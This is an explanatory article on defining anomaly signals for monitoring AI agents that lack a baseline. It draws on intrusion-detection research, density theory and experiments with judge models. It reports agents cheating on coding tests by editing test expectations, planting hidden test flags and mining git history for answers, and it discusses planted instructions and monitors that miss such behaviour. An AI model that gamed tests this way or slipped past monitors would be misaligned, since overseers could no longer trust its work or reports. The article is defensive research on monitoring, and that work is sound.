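# Defining anomaly signals for AI agents that have no baseline of normal behaviour

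## What it means to call an agent's output anomalous

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that do not fit an expected pattern. Banks use it to catch stolen credit cards, network operators to catch break-ins, and engineers to find faults in spacecraft. Statisticians have worked on the problem since the nineteenth century, and researchers applied it to AI agents in 2025 and 2026. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by writing text and calling tools, such as a database query or a function that sends money. Most established methods start from a record of normal behaviour. Agents often have no such record, so it is not obvious what "anomalous" means for them.

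### From trajectory to action

The software that watches an agent is the observation layer, or monitor. It reads the trajectory, which is the ordered record of one run: messages, tool calls and their results. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, a method for finding faulty steps in agent runs, write a trajectory as

$$T = \{I, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \dots, (r_n, a_n, o_n)\}$$

Here $I$ is the instruction. At each step $t$, the agent writes a thought $r_t$, takes an action $a_t$, and receives an observation $o_t$ from the environment.

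A support agent for an online shop might answer 1,000 customer emails a day. It can look up orders and issue refunds, and it starts work today with no logs. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, reads that the customer paid $40, calls the refund tool for $40 and writes an apology. These steps form one trajectory with two tool calls. Each action depends on everything before it, which is why *TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on securing agents, defines an agent's behaviour as a policy: a rule that maps the history of interactions to the next action. Problems can enter that history through a user who asks for something outside the agent's job, or through a tool result that an attacker has crafted to steer the agent.

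*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) warns that many failures, including faulty reasoning, tools the agent never used and endless loops, stay implicit in the final output and become visible in the trajectory. Reading only the final reply takes less work but can miss these failures. The paper recommends automatic alerts on unusual tool-call sequences, repeated failed steps and reasoning that departs from expected patterns. Calling something "unusual" or "expected" requires a comparison, and on the support agent's first morning there are no earlier runs to compare with.

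The monitor computes anomaly signals from the trajectory. A signal can be a yes/no test, such as whether the agent refunded an order it never looked up, or a quantity, such as the number of refund calls in one run. A numerical signal is an anomaly score if higher values mean stranger behaviour. If the score exceeds a threshold someone has chosen, the monitor writes a log entry, alerts a person or stops the agent. The threshold affects how much time people spend reviewing false alarms. If the monitor flags 2% of normal trajectories (its false alarm rate), the support agent's 1,000 emails a day produce about 20 false alarms.

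Some methods output a label instead of a score. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of the field, distinguishes between the two. With scores, an analyst can move the threshold or rank the cases and read only the most anomalous few. Labelling techniques don't give the analyst this direct control. TrajAD uses labels. At fixed intervals, a small language model reads the history so far and prints either "normal" or "anomaly" with the number of the first faulty step. If it prints "anomaly", the system halts the run, restores the environment to its state before that step and lets the agent try again.

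### A different mechanism

Statisticians most often quote the definition in Hawkins's *Identification of Outliers* (1980), which describes an outlier as an observation that deviates so far from the others as to "arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". We can observe only the deviation and have to guess at the mechanism that produced it.

The same network weights produce every reply an agent gives, so in a narrow sense its mechanism never changes. It makes more sense to define the mechanism as the operator's instructions, the model, the tools and the ordinary stream of customer emails taken together. An email with planted instructions then counts as a different mechanism, and so does a database that has started to return other people's orders. Suppose the support agent issues twenty refunds in one run. A planted instruction or a loop could cause that, but so could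 a customer whose twenty plates all arrived broken, in which case nothing is wrong. Hawkins's wording fits this well, because the deviation justifies only a suspicion that the mechanism is different.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) describes a finer vocabulary that some researchers use. If normal means "cat", a dog is an anomaly, because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed, is an outlier, because it is improbable but still a cat. A newly bred kind of cat is a novelty, and the idea of normal should be updated to include it. The review then drops the distinction, since the same methods detect all three. For the shop, the distinction matters once the alarm has gone off, because each case needs a different response. Planted instructions are an anomaly and call for an investigation. The broken plates are an outlier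 and need no action. The first email about a product that went on sale this morning is a novelty, and the monitor should be revised to account for it.

### Single events, contexts and collections

Chandola and colleagues sort anomalies by how much else the observer must look at to see them.

A *point anomaly* is strange by itself. The support agent refunds $9,000 when the dearest article in the shop costs $300.

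A *contextual anomaly* is strange only because of its context. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a shopper who spends $1,000 in Christmas week every year and then spends $1,000 in a week in July. They separate contextual attributes (the date) from behavioural attributes (the amount) and note that whoever formulates the problem has to specify the context. For the support agent, the obvious context is the customer's request. An $80 refund is ordinary after a complaint about a broken lamp but strange after a question about opening hours.

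A *collective anomaly* is a group of items that are anomalous together, though each is unremarkable alone. In the survey's example from computer security, a buffer overflow, a remote login and a file transfer in sequence make up a typical attack, though each also occurs harmlessly elsewhere in the log. The support agent might refund forty different orders in one afternoon, each for $45 and after a plausible complaint, but all to the same bank card. No monitor that scores trajectories one at a time will catch this.

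Context is harder to handle for agents than for credit cards because most of it is free text. Ruff and colleagues distinguish low-level anomalies, such as a typing error, from semantic ones, such as a review posted under the wrong product. Semantic anomalies can be very similar to normal cases in the raw data. In their illustration, a white cat resembles a dog more than it resembles other cats when the images are compared pixel by pixel. Likewise, two refund emails can share nearly every word even though one confirms a refund the agent never made.

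### Three ways to draw the line

In the 1980s and 1990s, computer security researchers proposed three things a monitor could compare behaviour with. These approaches differ most in how they treat behaviour that nobody anticipated.

*Misuse detection* starts from a list of bad behaviour. *An Application of Pattern Matching in Intrusion Detection* (Kumar and Spafford, 1994) describes it as writing down known attack patterns precisely and watching for them. For the support agent, the list might include "sends one customer's address to another customer". Anything not on the list passes as normal, so the approach is, as Kumar and Spafford concede, of little use against unknown future attacks.

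*Specification-based detection* starts from a list of what is allowed and treats anything else as a violation. Ko (1995), in *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, proposed it because misuse detection only works for vulnerabilities that people already know about, and vulnerabilities are often subtle. His group wrote specifications for Unix programs that run with special rights, based on each program's function and the system's security policy, and an execution monitor reported every violation. The prototype caught the several known attacks the group tested, but this is only weak evidence that it would catch new ones. A specification for the support agent might permit one refund per order, up to the price paid. Such a rule suits a tool call, but listing every sentence the agent may write is much harder.

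*Anomaly detection* in the narrow sense starts from a profile, which is a model of what is usual. Kumar and Spafford imagine a user who works only from nine to five, so activity on the account late at night might be an intrusion. This approach treats unlisted behaviour as more suspicious the further it is from the profile, rather than simply allowing or forbidding it. It can therefore catch an attack that nobody has described, but it needs a profile, unlike the other two approaches.

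A method's name doesn't reliably show which of these it uses. TrajAD has "anomaly detection" in its full title, but Liu and colleagues define anomalies as a list of defects: the agent fails the task, takes needless steps, or carries on when it should have stopped. They injected one of these defects into each of a set of good trajectories to build a dataset of 63,484 examples, half normal and half defective. They trained their model on about 90% of the dataset and kept the rest for testing. Because normal and defective examples are equally common, the model learns to recognise the listed faults rather than what is rare. This puts the method closer to misuse detection, and the model has seen no examples of faults outside the list.

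Most security systems of Kumar and Spafford's day combined a statistical part with a list of known attacks, and one approach can also supply material for another. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that brings distinctive agent behaviours to a human reviewer without any categories of misbehaviour fixed in advance. The case for it rests partly on an action that its developers considered suspicious and that a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated as harmless when they asked it to judge. Once a person has recognised such a behaviour, it can go on a list. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, adding examples found this way to the prompts of weaker judge models raised their AUC by up to 6.5 percentage points. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen good one.)

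### Anomalous and wrong are separate questions

Misbehaviour is behaviour that the people responsible for the agent would reject, so it depends on what they want, and counting how often something happens cannot settle whether it is misbehaviour. COAST's *Intrusion Classification*, a 1999 page from a security group at Purdue University, similarly says that every intrusion is relative to a security policy, while an anomaly is only a possible symptom of an intrusion. Kumar and Spafford list all four combinations of intrusive or not and anomalous or not, and give each a probability above zero. The four combinations for the support agent are as follows.

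| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare** | An email contains planted instructions, and the agent refunds forty strangers' orders | A customer writes in Latin, and the agent answers in Latin |
| **Common** | In one reply out of five, the agent promises two-day delivery, which the shop does not offer | The agent looks up an order and gives its delivery date |

Rare trajectories can be harmless and common ones harmful, and an invented example shows how much this matters. In this example, the shop's agent produces 1,000 trajectories in a day. Of these, 30 are rare, including 3 that are harmful, and another 200 contain the false delivery promise, which is also harmful. A detector that identifies rarity perfectly would flag exactly the 30 rare trajectories. Its precision for misbehaviour, meaning the share of flagged trajectories that are real cases, would be 3 in 30, or 10%, and it would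 find only 3 of the 203 harmful trajectories.

Security researchers could accept this mismatch because they were looking for intruders. Kumar and Spafford state the premise of anomaly-based intrusion detection as "intrusive activity is a subset of anomalous activity". They find it reasonable for an outsider who breaks into an account without knowing its owner's habits, but add that an intruder can also proceed by steps that are not individually anomalous. The premise is weaker still for agents, because an agent's error can be part of its own habits, with no outsider involved. A language model that misunderstands the shop's delivery policy will tend to misunderstand it in every conversation where delivery comes up.

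### How a baseline can be missing

A baseline is a description of normal behaviour against which to compare new behaviour. A statistical baseline, called a reference distribution, records how often each score occurs when the agent behaves normally. *What are outliers in the data?*, from the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, requires normal observations to be characterised before abnormal ones can be singled out. But Ruff and colleagues point out that the true law of normal behaviour is known only in a few settings, such as certain laws of physics, though sometimes people can specify it themselves, as legislators do. In all other cases, people have to estimate it from data.

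Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, in *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, recorded short sequences of system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, and used them to tell normal from abnormal runs of common Unix programs. They collected normal behaviour in two ways that an agent's operator can also try: they exercised as many normal uses of a program as possible, and they traced the program while real users worked with it.

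A new agent has no past behaviour from which to define what is normal. The shop's staff can write test emails and record what the agent does with them, but customers will make requests that the staff didn't think to test.

More data helps less than one would hope with *open-ended tasks*. Chandola and colleagues write that it is very difficult to define a region that contains every possible normal behaviour, and Ruff and colleagues add that normal cases can differ from one another as much as they differ from anomalies. The Unix researchers worked with a small set of system calls, 183 in one version of the SunOS operating system, whereas the support agent composes sentences, which can vary far more.

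A *record that may already contain misbehaviour* is a subtler problem because it looks like a baseline. After a month the shop will have about 30,000 trajectories. If the false delivery promise was there from the first day, a profile built on that log will include it as normal. The share of anomalous cases in data that people treat as normal is called contamination, and even curated data has some. Liu and colleagues started from 37,625 expert demonstrations, runs meant to show how to do a task, and had a language model check their reasoning. The model rejected 3,189, more than 8%, though some rejections may be mistakes. Contamination can also be deliberate. Kumar and Spafford warn that intruders who know about a statistical monitor can gradually shift its profile until an attack looks normal.

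For a *model that was just updated*, the operator has a long and perhaps clean record, but it describes a different agent. The shop's supplier replaces the language model overnight, and the next morning the agent writes longer replies and looks up each order twice before refunding it. All 1,000 of that day's trajectories deviate from last month's log. Hawkins's suspicion that a different mechanism generated them is correct, but the shop still does not know whether any customer received the wrong refund.

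## Why a monitor needs a stated definition before it can act

On the morning after the model update, the shop's monitor has to handle each of the 1,000 trajectories. It could raise an alert for all of them, since they all differ from last month's log, or for none, since the difference may just be the new model's style. Neither response would help the shop find a wrong refund among them.

### From acting to defining

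A monitor that acts on trajectories has to treat some of them differently from others, rather than stopping every run or only logging them all.

Treating trajectories differently takes a rule, which one can write as a function $g$ from a trajectory $T$ to a response:

$$g(T) \in \{\text{log}, \text{alert}, \text{stop}\}$$

In a simple monitor, $g$ is an anomaly score and a threshold. A monitor can avoid a rule about content only by choosing at random, which works surprisingly well for some purposes. In the invented day with 203 harmful trajectories among 1,000, a person who read 30 at random would find about six harmful ones, whereas the 30 rare trajectories contained three. But no shop would stop refunds at random, and the person reading the sample still needs to know what to look for.

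If nobody states the rule, the monitor's setup determines it. Suppose an engineer builds the score from the length of the reply and the number of tool calls, because both are easy to count. The shop has then decided, without discussing it, that long replies are suspicious and that their content is irrelevant. After the update, every score goes up, but a false promise of two-day delivery in a short reply has no effect on the score. Default settings also determine the rule. Software that flags the top 1% of scores will produce ten alerts a day whether the agent harmed nobody or 200 people. If the shop instead uses a judge, meaning a language model that reads trajectories and rates them, the rule is whatever that model learned to rate as suspicious, and it can change when the supplier updates the judge.

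A rule that nobody has stated is hard to test, audit or correct. To measure a false alarm rate, someone has to sort a sample of trajectories into normal and abnormal. If two employees at a shop do this without a definition, one may count the agent's "you should have it in two days" as a false promise and the other as a friendly guess, so the measured rate depends on who did the sorting. If a customer asks why the shop held back her refund, "the score was 0.83" doesn't include a reason she can dispute. When the monitor misses something, the shop can add a line to a written definition. Without one, it can only change the settings and see what happens.

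Engineers can test a monitor whose rule they can't read, but they still need a definition of the faults it should find. Nobody can read TrajAD's rule off the network's weights, yet Liu and colleagues could measure how well it finds faulty steps because every example in their dataset carried a label, and the labels defined the faults by example. "Stated" should therefore have a broad meaning here. A list of categories, a specification such as one refund per order, a formula with a threshold, or a set of labelled cases counts as a stated definition if a second person could apply it to a new trajectory and usually reach the same answer.

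The definition doesn't have to be complete, and the shop can revise it later. The shop also doesn't need a record of past behaviour to write it. It could have written "never refund more than the customer paid" before the agent answered its first email.

### Logging everything and deciding later

An operator who doesn't yet know what to look for might prefer to record every trajectory and work out later what counts as anomalous. This is a sensible instinct for a new agent. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone*, a commentary on recent security incidents, argues that investigators need to replay exactly what the agent saw, what it did, and how people and security systems responded. A log also lets the shop apply a new definition to old runs. Once somebody notices the false delivery promise, they can search last month's replies for the customers who received it.

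Keeping a log still involves deciding what to keep. SC Media gives the example of an agent that follows instructions planted in somebody else's web page. If the page later changes or disappears and nobody saved a copy, investigators may be unable to reconstruct what the agent read. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, a software company's security chief describes AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it.

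Even a full record takes time to read. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* covers a survey by Salt, a security software company, of more than 380 security and technology professionals. More than six in ten believed they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what a particular agent did the day before. Only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that began to behave unexpectedly.

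By then the agent may have done something irreversible. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) summarises an assessment of 100 commercial and publicly available agents by independent researchers. They found that 37% scored well on logging but poorly on the defences that prevent or limit harm. A further 38% complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond. For those agents, a good definition of an anomaly helps only if the check runs before the tool call.

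How much harm a delay does depends on what the agent does. According to SC Media, the AI-driven break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. Someone who read the logs once a day could have been some 3,900 actions behind, but would still have had a chance to interrupt the attack. The shop can correct a false delivery promise the next morning with a second email, but if the agent has sent forty refunds of $45 to one stranger's bank card, the shop has lost $1,800 and may not get it back.

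Deciding later still requires a rule for choosing which trajectories to open, because the shop can't read them all every day. At two minutes each, 1,000 trajectories take more than 33 hours to read.

### Leaving it to a capable model

People often recognise strange behaviour without a written definition, and a strong language model might do the same. Using such a model as a judge is a serious proposal for monitoring an agent without a baseline, because the model can read free text and draw on general knowledge of how people and software behave.

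*Hodoscope* reports a small test in which a model flagged an exploit only after it was given a description of that exploit. The test used an action from SWE-bench, which uses real software faults to measure whether an agent can write the repair itself. In some runs, the project's stored history accidentally included the repair, and a coding model called iQuest-Coder-V1 found it by running `git log`, a command that lists the changes made to a project. Hodoscope's developers showed this action word for word to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it to look for suspicious or problematic patterns. The model called it "a routine investigation step". It flagged the action after the developers added that some agents are known to exploit `git log` to retrieve the answer.

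This evidence comes from one action and one judge. The developers don't describe a control in which the judge received the same warning with an innocent use of `git log`. A warning that names a command might lead a model to flag every use of it, so the second answer is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks.

The first answer is more informative. Programmers routinely run `git log`, and looking up how a colleague fixed a bug is normally good practice. It was cheating here only because SWE-bench measures whether the agent can find the fix alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was right by the usual standards of programming, but it lacked a fact about this test. Similarly, a judge reading the support agent's replies would not know the shop's delivery policy unless somebody supplied it. A more capable model might infer such facts from context more often, and Hodoscope does not claim that judges will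 stay this unreliable. But a judge that has not seen the delivery policy can only guess what it says, because the policy is whatever the shop decided.

The developers also ran a larger experiment on how much to tell a judge. They had four models read whole trajectories from ImpossibleBench, the coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, and score each one for suspicion from 0 to 1. In the basic prompt, they asked the judge whether the agent had solved the task honestly or cheated to pass the tests. They let it use its own judgement, but told it that the task's specification took priority over the tests, that giving up was fine, and that modifying a test was never acceptable.

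A second version of the prompt added six examples of cheating, which the developers had picked by hand from Hodoscope's output in under ten minutes. In one, the agent replaced the expected result in a test. In another, it inserted a hidden flag into the source code and wrote in a comment that the flag was for special behaviour in tests.

| Judge | AUC, basic prompt | AUC, with examples | Cheating caught, basic prompt | Cheating caught, with examples |
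|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

AUC here is how often the judge scores the cheating run higher in a random pair of one cheating and one honest run, so 0.5 is chance. With the examples, GPT-4o-mini ranked about 32 pairs in 100 wrongly instead of 38, while GPT-5.4-mini got worse, from about 3 to about 7.

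The last two columns show the share of cheating runs that each judge catches when the threshold lets it flag 5% of honest runs. At that threshold, GPT-4o-mini catches nothing with either prompt, so its better AUC wouldn't help an operator who can't accept a higher rate of false alarms. GPT-5.4-mini catches almost a third fewer cheating runs after the prompt change.

The Hodoscope paper suggests that the examples told the stronger model little it didn't already know and may have anchored it on particular tricks, at the expense of its broader reasoning. If so, the examples had the same effect as a definition that is too narrow, because the judge looked for the six listed cases and neglected the general idea they were meant to illustrate. This apparently happened even though the prompt called the examples non-exhaustive.

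Narrowness is a plausible cause of the drop, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The judge may instead have applied the examples too broadly and given high scores to honest edits that resembled them. One of the six examples is a change that makes a program recognise more kinds of mock objects, the stand-ins that programmers use in tests, and plenty of legitimate edits look similar. Missed cheating and false suspicion would both lower the AUC, and the published averages don't separate them. The developers also didn't vary the number or choice of examples. GPT-5.4-mini ran with a high reasoning setting and GPT-5.4-nano with none, so the difference between those two may not come from the models alone.

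GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.967 without any examples, which is the best evidence here for trusting a capable model, but its basic prompt already contained a definition. The prompt stated the purpose of the task, what takes priority when the specification and the tests conflict, one thing that is always forbidden and one that is always allowed. In the `git log` case, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked only to look for suspicious patterns. The two set-ups differ too much for a clean comparison, but together they favour stating the purpose and priorities first and adding examples with care. For the shop, the rule "promise only what the delivery page promises" covers two-day delivery, next-day delivery and any new promise the agent makes later, while six examples of the two-day promise might lead a judge to look for the words "two days".

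### How far practice leaves the definition open

Some companies write the definition first. Scale AI tests other firms' agents by attacking them before launch. According to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, its team starts each project with a "harm taxonomy" of around 15 categories, some general, such as violence, and others specific to the client, such as bad legal advice. For each category, the team writes examples of safe, bad and borderline output. The six examples in the Hodoscope experiment all showed cheating, so the judges saw no honest work that came close to cheating. Whether safe and borderline examples would have prevented GPT-5.4-mini's decline is untested, but it would be easy to try.

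In the same article, Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, warns about rules that conflict. An agent may be told never to access personal data and also to answer only the user who asked the question, but it can't confirm who that user is without looking at personal data. He recommends writing down the reason for each rule and its priority. The support agent faces this conflict whenever it checks that an order belongs to the person asking for the refund.

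Official documents are less specific. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act concerns human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It calls for overseers who can monitor a system with the aim of "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The Act defines dozens of terms, but not "anomaly". The wording suggests that an anomaly differs from a dysfunction or unexpected performance, but the Act doesn't explain how, so others have to work that out.

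*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US NIST report, draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It finds that people across the field agree on the need to monitor AI systems after release, but that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are still at an early stage. It lists "What to monitor?" as an open question.

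Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories and attach a question to each. The functionality question is whether the system continues to work as intended, and the compliance question is whether it follows the relevant regulations and directives. An operator can't answer either from a log alone, because each also requires a standard to compare the log against. Others have already written the compliance standard, but the operator has to state what it intended the system to do.

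Surveys of companies are vague in the same way. In Salt's survey, as ITPro reports, 49.8% of respondents had confirmed or suspected that an agent took an action in the past year that wasn't intended, expected or authorised. These are three different standards, so the figure can't show how many companies had an agent that broke a rule and how many were merely surprised. If the support agent refunds $80 to a customer who only asked about opening hours, the refund may be within its authority, but nobody would expect it. The two-day delivery promise appears in one reply out of five, so the staff may well expect it by now, though nobody intended it.

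In November 2026, Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, published a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, IT Brew reports. One question was how effective their organisations were at establishing and maintaining baselines for normal agent behaviour. According to the company's announcement, 46% answered "not at all effective". Help Net Security reports that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, which leaves about one in seven in between. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour, but it is unclear whether this figure and the 46% come from the same question.

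That is an odd distribution for a self-rating. Only about half of the organisations maintained baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins, so many of the lowest ratings may come from teams that haven't tried. Respondents may also have understood "normal" differently. Nobody checked the ratings against actual performance, and Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in the answer, so the survey is better evidence of disagreement than of how well anyone's monitor works.

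Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles. These are partly the same problem, because a team that hasn't defined normal activity can't tell which of its alerts are false. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that every agent should have an owner who establishes what is normal for it.

Google's new monitoring service already includes its own definitions. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* lists five kinds of trouble the service looks for: tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, failures that spread through a workflow, rogue agents, and exhaustion of resources such as computing power. The service works in three layers. Lightweight statistical and machine-learning models scan the traffic for unusual sessions. A reasoning step then examines those sessions and returns a verdict with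 an explanation. Where necessary, a third layer checks individual tool calls and their parameters.

Some anomalies, such as infinite loops, have a fairly clear test. Others depend on facts about the operator. Tool misuse includes using a tool in "unintended ways", so somebody has to know what the operator intended. Rogue agents include those that deviate from their system instructions, which makes the operator's prompt part of the definition, even if its author didn't write it with monitoring in mind.

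Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives an example that shows why the definition matters. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The session contains no error and no explicit policy breach. The first layer of Google's system flags the session because of the number and repetition of the calls. The second layer classifies the calls as systematic scraping and reports resource exhaustion, with critical severity and a probability of 95%. The recommended responses include blocking the tool for that user.

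If the user works for a competitor, the detection is correct. If she is doing the annual stock count, the agent did what she asked, and blocking the tool stops the count. The calls could be identical in both cases. The 95% figure doesn't resolve this because it doesn't show whether the operator allows this user to read the whole catalogue.

The service analyses sessions without delaying them, so by the time it reports a finding, the calls that led to it have usually gone through. An application can then compare the finding's severity and probability with thresholds set by its operator, and block later calls. The operator chooses how strongly to react, but Google's categories determine much of what gets reported. Achuth Narayan Rajagopal, an engineer at Google, says the company is working on a way for users to "define what anomalies mean in the context of their business" by combining plain-language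 descriptions with fixed rules. Users will also be able to check a new definition against past traffic. A shop whose agent started this morning could write a definition at once, but it has no past traffic, so it would have to test the definition on emails its staff made up.

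## Why rare output is not the same as anomalous output

If the shop defined an anomalous output as one with low probability, it would flag harmless outputs such as the answer in Latin. An output's rarity also depends on how someone measures it, and two reasonable measures can rank the same pair of outputs in opposite orders.

### Density level sets

On a continuous scale, such as the time the agent takes to reply, any exact value has probability zero. Statisticians therefore use a density, which is probability per unit of the scale. If $h$ is the density of the observed behaviour, the density level set at level $\rho$ is

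$$\{x : h(x) > \rho\}$$

Values inside the set count as normal and values outside it as anomalous.

A density depends on what one counts as a unit. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) make this choice explicit in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. They compare the unknown distribution of the data, $Q$, with a known distribution, $\mu$, called the reference measure. (This differs from the reference distribution of a baseline, which records normal scores.) The density $h(x)$ is how many times more probable values near $x$ are under $Q$ than under $\mu$.

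Suppose 98% of the shop's refunds are for $100 or less and 2% are for between $100 and $300. If $\mu$ is spread evenly from $0 to $300, a third of it falls in the lower band and two thirds in the upper. Treating each band as one block, the density is 0.98/0.333 = 2.94 in the lower band and 0.02/0.667 = 0.03 in the upper. At $\rho = 0.1$, every refund above $100 is anomalous. With the same refunds and the same $\rho$, suppose instead that $\mu$ describes thieves who keep their amounts small, with 90% of it at or below $100. The densities become 1.09 and 0.2, so no refund is anomalous.

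Steinwart and colleagues conclude that "anomalies are actually modeled by both µ and ρ", and they prove it by turning the problem into a guessing game. Someone mixes observations from $Q$ and $\mu$, taking a share $s = 1/(1+\rho)$ from $Q$, and asks where each came from. The probability that $x$ came from the data is

$$P(\text{data} \mid x) = \frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x) + 1 - s}$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $h(x) > \rho$, so the level set is the best possible classifier for telling the data from $\mu$. Choosing $\mu$ and $\rho$ means choosing what anomalies look like and how common they are. At $\rho = 0.1$, there is one anomaly for every ten observations from the data. Many popular detectors, including those based on nearest-neighbour distance, implicitly use a uniform $\mu$, so their users assume that anomalies are equally likely everywhere on the scale.

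Once engineers state $\mu$, they can draw artificial anomalies from it, train an ordinary classifier to separate them from the data, and estimate the classifier's error on a test set without any real anomalies. That error measures performance against the anomalies they assumed, and real ones may differ.

Clémençon and Thomas (2017), in *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, prove that ranking observations by density is optimal under a criterion that favours the smallest region holding a given share of the data. They measure size by ordinary length, area or volume, and the ranking is optimal relative to that measure, so the theorem does not make $\mu$ unnecessary.

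### The same data on another scale

Even if someone knew the density exactly, it would not determine the outliers. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue this from a principle that is hard to reject: with unlimited data and a perfect model, the verdict on an event should stay the same if someone records that event in another, fully reversible way. Densities violate this principle. If $y = f(x)$, then

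$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|dy/dx|}$$

The density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

If a quantity $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $p(x) = 2x$, the density is 0.2 at $x = 0.1$ and 1.8 at $x = 0.9$, so 0.1 appears nine times rarer. Recording $y = x^4$ instead loses no information, because the fourth root of $y$ is $x$. The density of $y$ is $p(x)$ divided by the derivative $4x^3$, which is 0.004 at the first point and 2.916 at the second. That gives densities of 50 and about 0.62, so the second point now appears rarer.

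| | Density of $x$ | Density of $y = x^4$ | Density of $y = x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.1$ | 0.2 | 50 | 1 |
| $x = 0.9$ | 1.8 | 0.62 | 1 |

On the new scale, 0.9 appears about 80 times rarer than 0.1. With $y = x^2$, the density is 1 everywhere, so no value is rarer than any other. The probability that $x$ is below 0.1 is 1% on all three scales, because a change of scale affects densities but not the probabilities of events.

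Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any ranking of points, a reversible transformation exists that makes the density follow it. Even if the distribution must be a familiar one, such as a bell curve, in two or more dimensions they can swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen outlier without changing the overall distribution.

These transformations are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh agree that people rarely choose input features to obstruct a detector. But they point out that ordinary processing, such as a camera's tuning, also transforms data, often in ways that nobody fully understands.

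Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, tested the argument for particle physics. They drew normal data from a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies from one centred on 1, then trained three detectors. Two scored rarity, one directly and the other by how poorly it reconstructed data it had compressed. The third was a classifier trained to distinguish a purely normal sample from a mixture with 10% anomalies. On the original scale, the two rarity detectors worked reasonably well. After a transformation that made the normal data uniform, they failed to find the anomalies, and after another they systematically rated normal data as more anomalous than the anomalies. The classifier performed equally well on all three scales. With realistic collision data the effect was smaller but not negligible. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee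 that rarity will identify anomalies, but rarity may still work on a particular scale.

The classifier was stable because it approximates a ratio of two densities. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2022), a paper on recognising unknown objects in road scenes, shows why such a ratio survives a change of scale. The derivative of the transformation appears in both densities and cancels. If anomalies are spread evenly over $x$ in the example above, their density is 1 at both points. On the $x^4$ scale, it becomes 250 and 0.34. Dividing the example's densities on that scale, 50 and 0.62, by these values gives the original 0.2 and 1.8. Chan and colleagues call the choice of a reference measure and the choice of a representation "largely equivalent". Picking a scale without describing the anomalies therefore amounts to assuming that they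 are uniform on that scale.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend a limited role for density without discussing Le Lan and Dinh's argument. (OOD means "out of distribution", which describes data from a different source than the training data.) They find it entirely reasonable to call a single point an outlier when its density is low, as hypothesis tests have long done. But they argue that density cannot tell two distributions apart. For example, if normal data follow a bell curve and foreign data follow a narrower one with the same centre, the foreign data have the higher average density. To tell distributions apart, they recommend the likelihood ratio, which catches the most foreign cases at any given false alarm rate if both distributions are known. Their defence of density works once someone has chosen a scale, but it doesn't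 explain how to choose one.

### Long and short texts

Text consists of separate symbols, so each string has an actual probability, and renaming the symbols doesn't change it. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their trick therefore doesn't carry over directly, but they see a similar arbitrariness in how people divide text into units and which inputs they treat as the same. Suppose the support agent has 1,001 equally probable replies to a valid complaint, of which 1,000 confirm the refund in different words and one refuses it. The refusal is exactly as probable as each individual confirmation, but when replies are grouped by meaning, refusing is a thousand times rarer than confirming.

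Length causes another disagreement. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. A token's surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A token with probability 13.5% has a surprisal of 2 nats, and one with probability 0.7% has about 5. A text's log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of its tokens' probabilities.

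| | Tokens | Surprisal per token | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 200 | 2 nats | −400 |
| Strange answer | 20 | 5 nats | −100 |

By total likelihood, the ordinary answer is stranger by a factor of $e^{300}$. Per token, the strange answer is stranger.

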